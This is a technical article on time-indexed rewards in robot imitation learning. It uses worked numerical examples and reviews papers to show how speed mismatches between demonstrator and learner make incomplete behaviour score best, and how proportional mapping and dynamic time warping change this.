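# Time-based matching in imitation learning: how the reward goes wrong when agents work at different speeds

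## Learning a reward from demonstrations and using time to match frames

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the learner, acquires a skill from recordings of another agent, the demonstrator, performing it. The learner is usually a robot or a simulated character. Some methods score the learner by comparing it with the demonstrator at the same moment, for example its tenth second with the demonstrator's tenth second. This works tolerably well when both agents do the task at the same speed and in the same way. When they don't, the score can favour behaviour that doesn't complete the task.

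### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that takes the state an agent is in (the angles of its joints, say, or a camera image) and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. In reinforcement learning the agent tries things, collects rewards and adjusts its policy so that the expected total goes up. In symbols, it looks for the policy that maximises

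$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else in this objective describes the task. If $r$ is wrong, the policy will be wrong too, and more training won't fix it.

Good rewards are hard to write by hand. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017) point out in *Imitation from Observation* that this is especially true when only a camera image can show whether the agent has succeeded. Designers can use demonstrations instead. The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The designer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrator and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call the resulting policies very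 fragile in their survey of the field, *Learning from Observation*. One wrong prediction can carry the learner into a state that the demonstrations never covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, so choosing one requires a further assumption. A cruder, related approach, which Burnwal and colleagues class as "reward engineering", skips most of the inference. The designer sets a fixed formula that scores how closely the learner resembles the demonstration, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise that score. Time-based matching is a form of reward engineering.

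### Video of a different body

Behavioural cloning needs the demonstrator's actions, which a video does not record. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) gives the example of a person who watches someone else move and sees the movement but not the muscle commands that produced it. Recovering the commands would not help much if the learner has a different body, since a gripper with two motors cannot use a human's muscle commands. Actions may not carry over even between robots. Burnwal and colleagues mention a robot with a low speed limit, which cannot mimic a fast one by copying its actions.

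An agent's embodiment is its body, including its shape, joints, gripper and dynamics (how it moves in response to a command). In *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, Hudson, Warnell and colleagues (2021) call it "embodiment mismatch" when the demonstrator and learner have different bodies, and complain that many recent algorithms don't account for it. Burnwal and colleagues note that even two robots of the same make can differ in their dynamics because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load.

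Agents with different bodies may do the same task in different ways. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five and drop them in together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to pick and place each pen separately. The team also filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another, using bare hands, gloves and various tools. Across the 93 videos, one five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average. Tweezers, which could move only one pen at a time, took 27.8 seconds, and a pair of workshop clamps took 38.1.

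A correspondence specifies which frame or state in one trajectory matches which in another. In the pen example, some frames of the tweezers video have no match. Once the tweezers have put two pens in the cup and left three on the table, no frame of the hand video looks the same, because there all the pens left the table together. Zakka and Zeng (2022), in *Robot See, Robot Do*, a blog post on the same work, describe specifying such matches manually as "surprisingly difficult and sometimes impossible". Some moments do match whatever body performs the task, and one of their examples is a table with no pens left on it.

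Comparing two frames also requires a measure of distance between them, and raw pixels make a poor one. Liu and colleagues observed that a rough match in pixel intensities is a poor indication of whether the agent is doing the task, unless the match is almost perfect. A hand and a metal gripper at the same stage of a task will differ in many pixels. Researchers therefore train a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (32 of them in several of these systems), so that images of the same stage end up close together, whether they show a hand or a gripper. Researchers must still decide which frame of one video to compare with which frame of the other.

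### The time-index reward

The easiest way to settle that question is to look at the clock. In its simplest form the time-index reward is

$$r_t = -\,d(x_t, y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$, $y_t$ is the demonstrator's state at the same step, and $d$ is a distance, usually between embeddings. The reward is zero when the two coincide and falls as they move apart. Over a whole episode, the best a learner can do is to shadow the demonstrator from the first frame to the last. The reward that Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used for a pouring robot is a close variant, with a squared distance and an extra term for precision at close range.

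This formula rewards the task rather than mere synchrony only if two conditions hold. The first is that the learner and the demonstrator work at the same pace. If the learner works at a constant fraction $k$ of the demonstrator's speed, then at step $t$ it has reached the stage that the demonstrator passed at step $kt$. Its frame $x_t$ should therefore be compared with $y_{kt}$, but the formula uses $y_t$, and the gap of $(1-k)t$ steps between them widens for as long as the demonstration lasts. In pen videos of average length, the hand finishes at 10.8 seconds, when the clamps are 28 per cent of the way through their own running time. For the remaining 27 seconds there is no demonstrator frame to compare with, so the designer must either cut the episode short or keep repeating the last frame, and the formula does not specify which.

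The other assumption is that the learner can reach a state close to each one the demonstrator passes through, and that it reaches them in the same order. A gripper that can hold only one pen has no state close to a hand holding five. Even with identical bodies, the order can differ. If the demonstrator picks up the blue pen first, a learner that starts with the red one loses reward, even though the order doesn't matter to the task.

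A difference in pace can cause problems even when the route is the same. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) simulated a point that had to travel eight metres without breaking a speed limit. The demonstrations all followed nearly the same path, but half were too fast for the point to match. The standard method they tried has no time index. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state transitions (pairs of consecutive states) from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner for transitions that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. That method reached the goal in 15 per cent of trials. When the researchers gave less weight to demonstrated transitions unlike anything the learner had experienced, success rose to 90 per cent. Results varied widely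 between the 20 training runs of each method, with standard deviations of 30 percentage points or more, though the difference in means is large. The standard method probably did badly because two positions a fixed interval apart encode a speed. Removing $t$ from the reward therefore doesn't by itself make a method insensitive to pace.

### When a mismatch becomes a misspecified reward

A reward is misspecified when the behaviour that scores highest is not the intended behaviour, though definitions vary in strictness. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified if it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective.

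A time-index reward will quite often misrank two mediocre attempts by a slow gripper, placing the one with fewer pens in the cup higher because the gripper happened to stay closer to the demonstrator's hand. Under the stricter definition this is already a fault, but it may do little harm in practice as long as the highest-ranked attempt still gets all five pens in. The failure is serious when some other behaviour ranks highest, because reinforcement learning will push the policy towards that behaviour.

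*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies faulty rewards by design error. A misweighted reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, a reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a domain, and an ontologically misspecified reward uses different ingredients from the true objective to capture the same concept. The time-index reward arguably fits the last category best, because the designer wants pens in a cup but the formula measures whether the learner is where the demonstrator was at the same second.

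### Three uses of elapsed time

Elapsed time enters imitation methods at three separate points, and the risks differ enough that it is worth keeping them apart.

Timestamps can supply the pairs of images that an embedding network learns to place close together. In the main version of their method, Sermanet and colleagues filmed each performance with two cameras and paired the frames taken at the same instant. These pairs are correct at any speed, because both frames show the same event. In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) paired the states of two different robots at the same time step of a skill that both had already learned. This pairing relies on their assumption that the robots work at "roughly the same rate".

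Time can also index the reward, as in the formula above. Once the embedding is trained, the step number selects the demonstrator frame for comparison. The frames compared can still be mismatched even if the training pairs were accurate. Sermanet and colleagues' two-camera pairs were accurate, but their reward still compared the robot's frame $t$ with the human's frame $t$.

Finally, time can label progress. Frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, a network learns to predict the label from the image alone, and its prediction can then serve as a reward. A slow learner fares better under this scheme because the reward depends on what the image shows, not on when the learner gets there. But the labels still assume a steady pace, since they treat the middle of the video as the middle of the task. If a demonstrator fumbles with the first pen for five seconds, the labels keep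 rising even though the task hasn't advanced. Burnwal and colleagues describe a related method, by Goo and Niekum, which trains a model on the order of the frames and rewards the learner according to the model's estimate of how much of the task is complete.

### Why researchers used time anyway

The main advantage of matching frames by time is that it needs no labels. Every video comes with frame numbers, whereas matching frames by their content requires a person to mark the matches or an algorithm to find them. Sermanet and colleagues thought it impractical to label a pouring task in enough detail for a robot, because someone would have to record, among other things, whether the hand touches the container, how far the container is tilted and how much liquid the cup holds. Even to measure how well their embedding aligned test videos, they had a person mark four key frames in each one. That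 is manageable for 30 short clips but not for all the tutorials on the internet.

Matching frames by time also enforces order, which some alternatives do not. Burnwal and colleagues discuss methods that match only how often the learner visits each state. If the demonstrator runs clockwise round a circle and the learner runs anticlockwise, they visit every point equally often, so the match is perfect. A time-index reward penalizes the mistake because the two are on opposite sides of the circle after a quarter of a lap.

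Zakka and colleagues argued against this in 2021, saying that a time index is only a heuristic for weak correspondence and "a constraining limitation" in tasks that agents need to perform at different speeds or whose subtasks have no fixed order. Such tasks violate the time-index reward's assumptions that agents work at the same speed and complete subtasks in the same order. Their method uses no reference trajectory and instead rewards closeness to the finished state.

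Earlier papers had raised similar concerns. Gupta and colleagues warned in 2017 that pairing by time step might not be robust if the agents worked at different rates, and they proposed a second procedure that re-estimates the pairs. Liu and colleagues, who assumed demonstrations "aligned in time", suggested that later work could relax the assumption. *To Follow or not to Follow* (2019) said that naively following a demonstration fails when the demonstrator's movement speed or degrees of freedom differ from the learner's. Zakka and colleagues added a concise statement of the problem for learners with very different bodies, and the pen videos, which show how large the differences in speed can get.

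They did not, however, test the time-index reward. To compare their method with Time-Contrastive Networks, they re-implemented the single-camera version of the embedding and replaced the time-indexed reward with distance to the goal, arguing that a time index does not apply across embodiments. This is reasonable if one already accepts the argument, but it means their results are not evidence of how badly the original reward would have done.

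*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, from a neighbouring problem in robot control. It describes a controller that helps a robot cope with faults by consulting a recording of its own fault-free run, so the demonstrator and the learner are the same machine. Normally the controller looks up the recording by phase, an estimate of how far through the movement the robot is. In one experiment it used the time step instead. Time indexing was competitive in some regimes but could degrade when a fault changed the robot's speed or made it drift from the recorded timing.

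## A worked example of a slower learner

A small example with exact numbers shows how a time-index reward goes wrong when two agents differ only in top speed. The best behaviour is calculated by arithmetic, and no policy was trained.

An agent stands on a line at position 0. Its task is to touch an object at position 4 and come back to 0. The demonstrator moves 2 units per step, so it passes through 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 and then waits at 0. The learner moves at most 1 unit per step and has 8 steps, so it can complete the task only by following the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

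A hard cap on movement per step is realistic. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm that takes 20 commands a second. Its controller carries out at most 5 centimetres of each command along any axis and cuts off the rest.

### Lateness

The states $x_t$ and $y_t$ are now positions on the line, so the learner's total cost is

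$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{8} |x_t - y_t|$$

and its total reward is $-C$. If the learner does the task, the gaps at the nine moments are 0, 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. The largest gap comes at step 4, when the learner touches the object, because by then the demonstrator is already home. If the learner never moves, the cost is only 8. Going out part of the way and turning round is cheaper still.

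| The learner turns back at | Time index, absolute distance | Time index, squared distance | Proportional mapping, absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never moves) | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 (does the task) | 14 | 36 | 0 |

No path costs less than 4 under the time index with absolute distance. At step 1 the learner has got no further than 1 and the demonstrator is at 2, so the gap is at least 1. At step 2 the learner has got no further than 2 and the demonstrator is at 4, so the gap is at least 2. Between steps 3 and 4 the demonstrator moves from 2 to 0, while the learner can move back by only 1, so it cannot match both positions:

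$$|x_3 - 2| + |x_4 - 0| \;\ge\; 2 - (x_3 - x_4) \;\ge\; 1$$

The three parts add up to 4, which is the total cost of turning back at 2. Other paths have the same cost, such as waiting a step at 2 before going home, but none of them goes beyond 2. For a total cost of 4, the learner must be at 2 or nearer home by step 3 and incur no further cost after step 4.

*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in a robot that lags behind a timed target. The error becomes "artificially large", and the controller may try to "skip" parts of the motion to catch up. On the line, the skipped part contains the object.

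Control engineers distinguish between following a path and tracking a trajectory. *Path-Following through Control Funnel Functions* (2018) explains that a trajectory fixes when the agent must be in each state, whereas a path fixes only the states and leaves the timing to a separate rule. The learner here can follow the demonstrator's path perfectly but can't match the demonstrator's timing. *Time Governors for Safe Path-Following Control* (2022) points out more generally that a trajectory has to be achievable at the specified times, which limits tracking in ways that don't apply to path following.

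*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a remedy: estimate how feasible each demonstration is for the learner and disregard those that are far from feasible. That makes sense when there are plenty of demonstrations to choose from, but a filter that judged the demonstration in this example by its timing would discard a usable route.

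### Changing the formula but keeping the clock

The problem remains with a squared distance between image features, which Liu and colleagues used and which gives large gaps more weight. On the line, squaring the distance raises the total penalty for completing the task to 36 and for standing still to 24. Turning back at 2 gives a penalty of 6, and a learner that can stop at fractions of a unit can reduce this to 5.5 by passing through 1.5 and 0.5 on the way back.

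Many current systems for humanoid robots use a bounded reward instead, so that one very bad moment cannot dominate the total. *PHUMA* (2025) lists the reward terms of one such system, BeyondMimic. These terms compare the robot's body with the reference motion at the same time $t$, and most have the form $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the gap and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. If we apply this form to absolute position in the line example, with a tolerance of one unit, doing the task earns 2.14 out of a possible 8 over steps 1 to 8, while standing still earns 5.04 and turning back at 2 earns 5.75.

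Discounting later rewards doesn't fix the problem either. The successful path and the one that turns back at 2 receive identical penalties up to step 3. After that, the learner that turned back receives no more penalties, while the successful one is penalized for four more steps, so turning back has the higher return at any discount factor above 0.

A large enough separate bonus for success would help. Suppose the learner receives $B$ for completing the task and the designer multiplies the imitation cost by a weight $\alpha$. Doing the task then earns $B - 14\alpha$ and turning back at 2 earns $-4\alpha$, so the bonus has to exceed $10\alpha$. Gupta and colleagues likewise added the imitation term to the task's own reward. They warned that with imperfect pairs it "may sometimes interfere with learning" once the policy is very good, though it usually helps early on, and suggested lowering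 $\alpha$ as training goes on. The table shows the same pattern. For a learner that starts out standing still, the imitation term helps as far as position 2, since the cost falls from 8 to 4, but from there to the object it works against the task.

The result also depends on the reward measuring only position. Suppose the state also records whether the agent has touched the object yet, and a disagreement on this adds $w$ to the distance. The demonstrator touches it at step 2 and a successful learner at step 4, so they disagree for two steps and the learner's total distance is $14 + 2w$. A learner that turns back at 2 disagrees from step 2 to step 8, for a total of $4 + 7w$. Once $w$ is greater than 2, doing the task gives the smallest total distance. An embedding that gives the touch a large weight could therefore make up for the errors that time-based matching introduces. But nobody sets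 $w$ directly in a learned embedding, so a designer would have to check how much weight the touch gets.

### Stretching the demonstration to fit

Proportional mapping matches frames by the fraction of the episode elapsed. The demonstrator needs 4 steps and the learner 8, so the learner's step $t$ is compared with the demonstrator's step $t/2$. When $t$ is odd, the mapping uses the position halfway between the two nearest recorded ones. The learner's targets become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The cost is now 0 for doing the task and 16 for standing still, and each extra unit of progress towards the object lowers it, as the last column of the table shows.

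Lateness, where the learner takes the same route at a constant fraction of the demonstrator's speed, is therefore simple to fix if the designer knows how long the learner will take and someone trims the recording. If the recording still includes the four steps the demonstrator spent waiting at 0, both sequences are 8 steps long, so the mapping pairs each step with itself and the total penalty for the task is 14 again.

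### A faster learner

If the two agents swap roles, the demonstrator moves 1 unit per step and takes 8 steps, while the learner can move up to 2 units per step. As long as the learner can slow down or wait, it can match the demonstration exactly, at a cost of 0, so the best-scoring behaviour is the intended one.

A faster learner gets no reward for its speed, though. If it does the task in 4 steps and waits at 0 for the other 4, the cost is 14, the same as for the slow learner's success, because a distance doesn't depend on which agent is ahead. The faster learner can still bring its cost to zero by slowing down to match the demonstrator, while a slower learner has no zero-cost path because it can't keep up. A time-index reward therefore tends to make a faster learner take longer than it needs to and to stop a slower learner from finishing.

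Li and colleagues found that human operators in a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement that the controller allowed. Policies that copy recorded actions can inherit a slow pace even without a reward, since they usually issue one action per time step of the demonstration, as *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes. *SAIL* (2025) describes a system that runs such policies faster but slows down for grasping, alignment and other delicate moments, so an agent that can move faster may not be able to do so throughout a task.

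### Uneven pace

Proportional mapping assumes that the ratio between the two speeds stays constant. Suppose instead that the learner can move 2 units per step on the way out, like the demonstrator, but only 1 on the way back, perhaps because it is dragging something. It has 6 steps, and again only one path completes the task: 0, 2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The mapping spreads the demonstrator's 4 steps evenly over these 6, giving the targets 0, 4/3, 8/3, 4, 8/3, 4/3, 0. The successful learner starts out ahead of the targets, then reaches the object a step before they do and leaves it sooner. Its gaps from the targets add up to 4. The plain time index would also give a total of 4, so stretching does not reduce the penalty for this learner.

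The smallest possible total gap is 4/3. One path that achieves it is 0, 4/3, 8/3, 3½, 2½, 1½, ½, which stops half a unit short of the object, never touching it, and finishes half a unit short of home. Every other optimal path also misses both the object and home. The targets come back at 4/3 units per step and the learner can manage only 1, so it loses at least 1/3 of a unit on its target with each step. Over the three steps home it loses at least 1, so the gaps at steps 3 and 6 add up to at least 1. By the same reasoning, the gaps at steps 4 and 5 add up to at least 1/3. The learner minimizes the total by splitting the error between the two ends, starting back from below 4 and ending above 0.

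This learner needs a clock that runs at the demonstrator's speed on the way out and at half that speed on the way back. The cost of the task is then 0. *DexEngine* (2026), which describes a system for turning human demonstrations into motions that a robot can execute, gives a rule that produces such a clock. The rule compares the speed each joint would need in each interval between frames with that joint's limit, and stretches the interval only where that speed is too close to the limit or exceeds it. Without its 15 per cent safety margin, the rule would stretch the demonstrator's four steps on the line by factors of 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 6. In the clips that the system kept, it lengthened the motion by 15 per cent on average.

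Uneven pace may be hard to notice from the length of a recording. In *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) adapted about 1,000 clips of human movement to four humanoid robots and let an optimiser choose the timing at every control step. Jogging and running clips became 1.13 to 1.42 times as long, depending on the robot. Jumps stayed at 0.96 to 1.03 times their original length because a slower take-off was followed by a faster recovery. Since the total lengths nearly match, a proportional mapping would barely change the timing of such a jump and would pair the wrong moments within it.

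The robot can also learn to adjust the clock. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) names a fixed rate of advance through the reference as a key limitation and adds a network that changes the rate at each step. These adjustments need limits, because otherwise the learner on the line could hold the clock at 0, stand still and incur no penalty. Kim and colleagues require the clock to start at the beginning, never run backwards and arrive at the end. Even these limits are not enough on the line, because the demonstrator starts and finishes at the same position. If the clock jumped from the first moment to the last, a learner that never moved would score perfectly.

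Dynamic time warping (DTW) closes the loophole because it requires every frame in both sequences to be matched. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DTW as a frequent choice for aligning demonstrations performed at different speeds.

### A different route

Adjusting the timing can't fix every mismatch. Suppose the demonstrator delivers three objects at once, as the hand in the pen videos did, while the learner has to carry them one at a time. The reward compares the number of objects delivered, which goes straight from 0 to 3 in the demonstration but through 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the learner's episode.

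Any order-preserving match that uses all of the learner's frames must pair its counts of 1 and 2 with counts in the demonstration, which contains only 0 and 3. The closest match for 1 is 0 and the closest for 2 is 3, each at a distance of 1. The learner's total distance is therefore at least 2 even when it succeeds, however the designer stretches or compresses the demonstration.

The penalty grows with the time the learner spends at the intermediate counts. If each delivery takes it 8 steps, it shows a count of 1 for eight frames and a count of 2 for eight more, so the penalty for success is 16. Suppose the recording ends as soon as the demonstrator has delivered its objects. A learner that never moves then gets a penalty of only 3, for the mismatch between its last frame and the demonstrator's. A learner that waits and delivers a single object on its final step gets a penalty of 2, which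 is the lowest possible. It leaves two of the three objects behind, even though the match keeps the frames in order and skips none. Letting the match ignore the learner's intermediate frames would remove the penalty for success, but the designer would then need a way to decide which frames are safe to ignore.

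## Two early systems that matched frames by time step

On the line, time-step matching fails because the learner can't keep up. Two systems from 2017 used the same kind of matching and learned their tasks quickly, one with simulated arms and the other with a real robot pouring beads. As far as their papers show, neither had a learner much slower than its demonstrator. They are good evidence that the method works when the speeds agree, but they provide almost no evidence about mismatched speeds.

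### Two simulated arms and their practice tasks

In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues transferred a skill from a simulated arm with three links to one with four. Each arm's state was a list of its joint angles and joint velocities. Because the two lists had different lengths, the researchers couldn't subtract one from the other and needed a common space in which to measure distance.

They built that space from easier tasks that both arms had already learned: reaching for a target, moving a block and putting a peg into a slot. For each practice task they paired the demonstrator's state $s^D$ at step $t$ with the learner's state $s^L$ at step $t$. They then trained two embedding networks, $f$ for the demonstrator and $g$ for the learner, with a similarity loss on each pair:

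$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \lVert f(s^D) - g(s^L) \rVert_2$$

This loss has a useless solution. If both networks return zero for every input, every pair matches perfectly. The team therefore trained two further networks, called decoders, to recover each arm's state from its embedding, and added their errors to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert s^D - \text{Dec}_D(f(s^D)) \rVert_2 + \lVert s^L - \text{Dec}_L(g(s^L)) \rVert_2$$

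Training minimises the sum of both losses over all pairs. One loss penalises an embedding that discards too much to reproduce the states, and the other penalises keeping details specific to one arm, since these hold the paired embeddings apart. Ideally, the embedding keeps what the two arms share, such as the position of the tip, which the networks must infer from joint angles because it isn't among their inputs.

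With $f$ and $g$ trained, the demonstrator performs a new task and the learner receives an extra reward at each step:

$$r_t = \alpha\, \lVert f(s^D_t) - g(s^L_t) \rVert_2$$

The paper prints the formula without a minus sign, so taken literally it rewards the learner for being far from the demonstrator. The surrounding text describes an incentive to match the demonstrator, so the intended reward must be $-\alpha$ times the distance. With the sign restored, it is the time-index reward with a learned embedding. The formula compares the two arms step by step, although Gupta and colleagues describe their aim as matching distributions of trajectories, which sounds looser.

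The new task was to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. The task's reward measured only how far the button was from its goal, so it gave an arm that had not yet touched the button no information about where to find it. The three-link demonstrator had learned with a cost function that also included a term for bringing the arm close to the button. The four-link arm's success rate stayed at 0 per cent through 75 iterations of training without the extra reward, but was almost perfect after 7 iterations with it. Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear combinations of the two arms' states that vary together, needed about four times as much experience to reach 60 per cent. Using all three practice tasks worked better than using any one of them.

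The embeddings covered only the state of the arm, not the button. In the line example, a large enough weight on whether the agent has touched the object makes completing the full task the optimal path. An embedding of joint angles and velocities has no such component, so the task's own reward had to supply that information. Gupta and colleagues used time-step matching to get the arm to the button, and used the button's movement to determine whether the arm had succeeded.

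Their other main experiment used a more unusual pair of arms. The demonstrator had a motor at each joint, while the learner had three tendons, one of which crossed both the shoulder and the elbow. The learner's state listed tendon lengths and speeds instead of joint angles. After both arms had practised reaching, the learner had to pull a block, which meant moving under and around it. Learning from scratch never exceeded 4.2 per cent success in 75 iterations, but with the transfer reward the arm learned the task. In this experiment the team also lowered $\alpha$ as training went on.

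### What unequal speeds do to the training pairs

The slow learner on the line shows why Gupta and colleagues worried about agents working at different rates. If the practice task were the trip to the object and back, the demonstrator would wait at 0 from step 4 onwards while the learner travelled home from 4. Pairing by time step would then match the demonstrator's 0 with the learner's 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the similarity loss would pull all five learner positions towards the same embedding. This is a partial version of the collapse that the reconstruction loss is meant to prevent, so training would have to compromise between the two losses. Real states also include velocities, which distinguish waiting from moving, but the pairs would still be wrong.

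The proposed remedy first trains $f$ and $g$ on the time-step pairs. It then runs dynamic time warping (DTW) in the resulting embedding to find better pairs, retrains the networks on those, and repeats both steps.

DTW will tend to keep any wrong pairs that $f$ and $g$ have fitted closely, because those pairs are now close together in the embedding. More importantly, DTW corrected only the pairs used for training. The transfer reward still compared step $t$ with step $t$, so a slow learner would have lost reward for being late even with a flawless embedding.

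On the button task, the alternating version also reached perfect success. On the tendon-driven arm, it performed much like plain time-step pairing. The researchers say this was probably because the data were "already quite time aligned across the domains". That seems plausible, since the same reinforcement learning algorithm had produced both arms' skills, using cost functions the team designed by hand. DTW had little misalignment to correct, so the comparison hardly tests whether it can handle a difference in speed.

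### A robot that learned to pour from one video

Sermanet and colleagues separated the two uses of time more cleanly. They trained their embedding network on triplets of images. An anchor image $x^a$ and a positive image $x^p$ show the same instant from two cameras, while a negative image $x^n$ comes from another moment in the same recording. The network has to satisfy

$$\lVert f(x^a) - f(x^p) \rVert_2^2 + m \;<\; \lVert f(x^a) - f(x^n) \rVert_2^2$$

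where $m$ is a fixed margin. The two views of one instant may look very different and neighbouring frames from one camera very alike, so the network has to rely on what changes over time, such as the pose of the hand or the amount of liquid in the cup. The only clock involved is the one the two cameras share.

For the pouring experiment, the training videos came to about an hour. A third of this showed people pouring, another third showed people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and the rest showed robot arms with cups. The team then gave a seven-joint arm a single video of a person pouring liquid and had it learn to pour orange beads. The clock of the demonstration came in at this point. With $v_t$ for the embedding of the video's frame $t$ and $w_t$ for that of the robot's frame $t$, the reward was

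$$R(v_t, w_t) = -\alpha \lVert w_t - v_t \rVert_2^2 - \beta \sqrt{\varepsilon + \lVert w_t - v_t \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights chosen by trial and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The squared term matters most when the embeddings are far apart, and makes for large policy updates early in training. The square-root term takes over at close range, where the squared term has become nearly flat, and helps the robot to fine-tune its movement.

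No choice of weights would fix this reward on the line. Turning back at 2 never leaves a larger gap than doing the task, so any reward that falls as distance grows will be higher for turning back.

The real robot still learned to pour. It made 10 attempts in each training iteration, and the researchers weighed the beads in the receiving container after each attempt. The robot was pouring consistently after 10 iterations with one human demonstration and after 20 with another. In simulation, an arm learned to move plates from one dish rack to another in 10 iterations, also of 10 attempts each.

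Rewards built on other embeddings failed to teach the robot to pour. One of these embeddings was trained on the same footage without pairing the simultaneous views. This is good evidence that pairing the views helps, but since the comparison changed the embedding and still matched frames by time step, it doesn't show whether comparing frame $t$ with frame $t$ was wise.

It is harder to tell whether the speeds matched. Sermanet and colleagues give both sequences the same length, $T$, but don't explain why they were equally long. They may have set the robot's episode to the length of the video, which would require the robot to pour in about the time a person takes. Or they may have resampled the video to fit the robot, which would be proportional mapping. The pouring clips they used to evaluate the embedding lasted about five seconds each, and an arm of this kind could perhaps pour that fast.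 If so, the intended behaviour earned the highest reward, and the conditions under which the reward goes wrong never arose in the experiment.

The kind of policy that both teams trained may have helped too. It chooses an action $u_t$ from the state $x_t$ according to

$$p(u_t \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}(K_t x_t + k_t,\; C_t)$$

that is, from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state. The subscripts on $K_t$, $k_t$ and $C_t$ mean that the policy has separate parameters for every time step, so it has a clock of its own and can learn what to do at step 40 independently of step 41. This makes it easier to follow a timed target, though it also fixes the number of steps, which leaves a slow learner no room to finish late.

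Sermanet and colleagues tested whether their embedding could match frames without using time steps. For each frame of one pouring video, they found the frame with the closest embedding in another video, then measured how far it was from the correct position according to a person's labels. The two-camera embedding was off by 18.8 per cent of the length of the relevant segment, compared with 28.1 per cent for a frame chosen at random. The embedding therefore carried some information about which frames corresponded, but a reward that relied on the nearest frame would have been noisy. Looking up each frame separately also lets matches fall out of order, a problem that DTW prevents.

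### How dynamic time warping works

Speech researchers developed DTW to compare recordings of people who talk at different rates. Take two sequences, $a_1, \ldots, a_M$ and $b_1, \ldots, b_N$, and let $c(i,j)$ be the distance between $a_i$ and $b_j$. Picture a grid with one cell for each pair of frames. A warping path is a route across the grid, and every cell on the route is a match. Pathak and colleagues give the three conditions that it has to meet:

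- It starts by matching the two opening frames and ends by matching the two closing ones.
- It never moves backwards in either sequence.
- Each move advances by one frame in one sequence or in both, so the path skips nothing.

The cost of a path is the sum of the distances in its cells. A grid of any size contains far too many paths to check one by one, but there is no need to. Let $D(i,j)$ be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to cell $(i,j)$. Such a route must have arrived from one of three neighbouring cells, so

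$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min_{(p,q)} D(p,q)$$

where $(p,q)$ stands for each of those three cells in turn: one frame back in the first sequence, one frame back in the second, or one frame back in both. The calculation starts from $D(0,0) = 0$, with all other cells on the outer edge set to infinity. The algorithm fills in the grid cell by cell. $D(M,N)$ is the DTW distance, and tracing the choices back from the last cell recovers the matches themselves. The work grows with $M \times N$.

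A path can advance in one sequence while staying in place in the other, so one learner frame can match several demonstrator frames, and vice versa. If the learner pauses for ten frames at position 2, all ten can match the demonstrator's single frame at 2 without adding to the total distance. But every demonstrator frame must be matched. If the learner never gets near the object, some frame of its episode still has to match the frame where the demonstrator touches the object, and the distance between those two frames counts towards the total.

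### What warping costs on the line

The demonstrator's frames are 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. Including the wait at the end of the recording makes no difference, because the learner's last frame can match all of the waiting frames. A learner that does the task passes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Its frames at 0, 2 and 4 match demonstrator frames exactly and in the right order. Each of the four frames at odd positions falls between two demonstrator frames and adds 1 to the total, which is therefore 4, compared with 14 when matching by time index.

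| The learner turns back at | DTW, absolute distance | DTW, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never moves) | 8 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (does the task) | 4 | 4 |

Turning back at 2 was the best option when frames were matched by time step. With DTW and absolute distance, it ties with doing the task at a total of 4. DTW matches the learner's frame at 2 to the demonstrator's 2, 4 and 2, which adds a distance of 2, and the learner's two frames at position 1 add 1 each. Squaring the distances makes doing the task the better option, with a total of 4 against 6, because one gap of 2 now counts as much as four gaps of 1.

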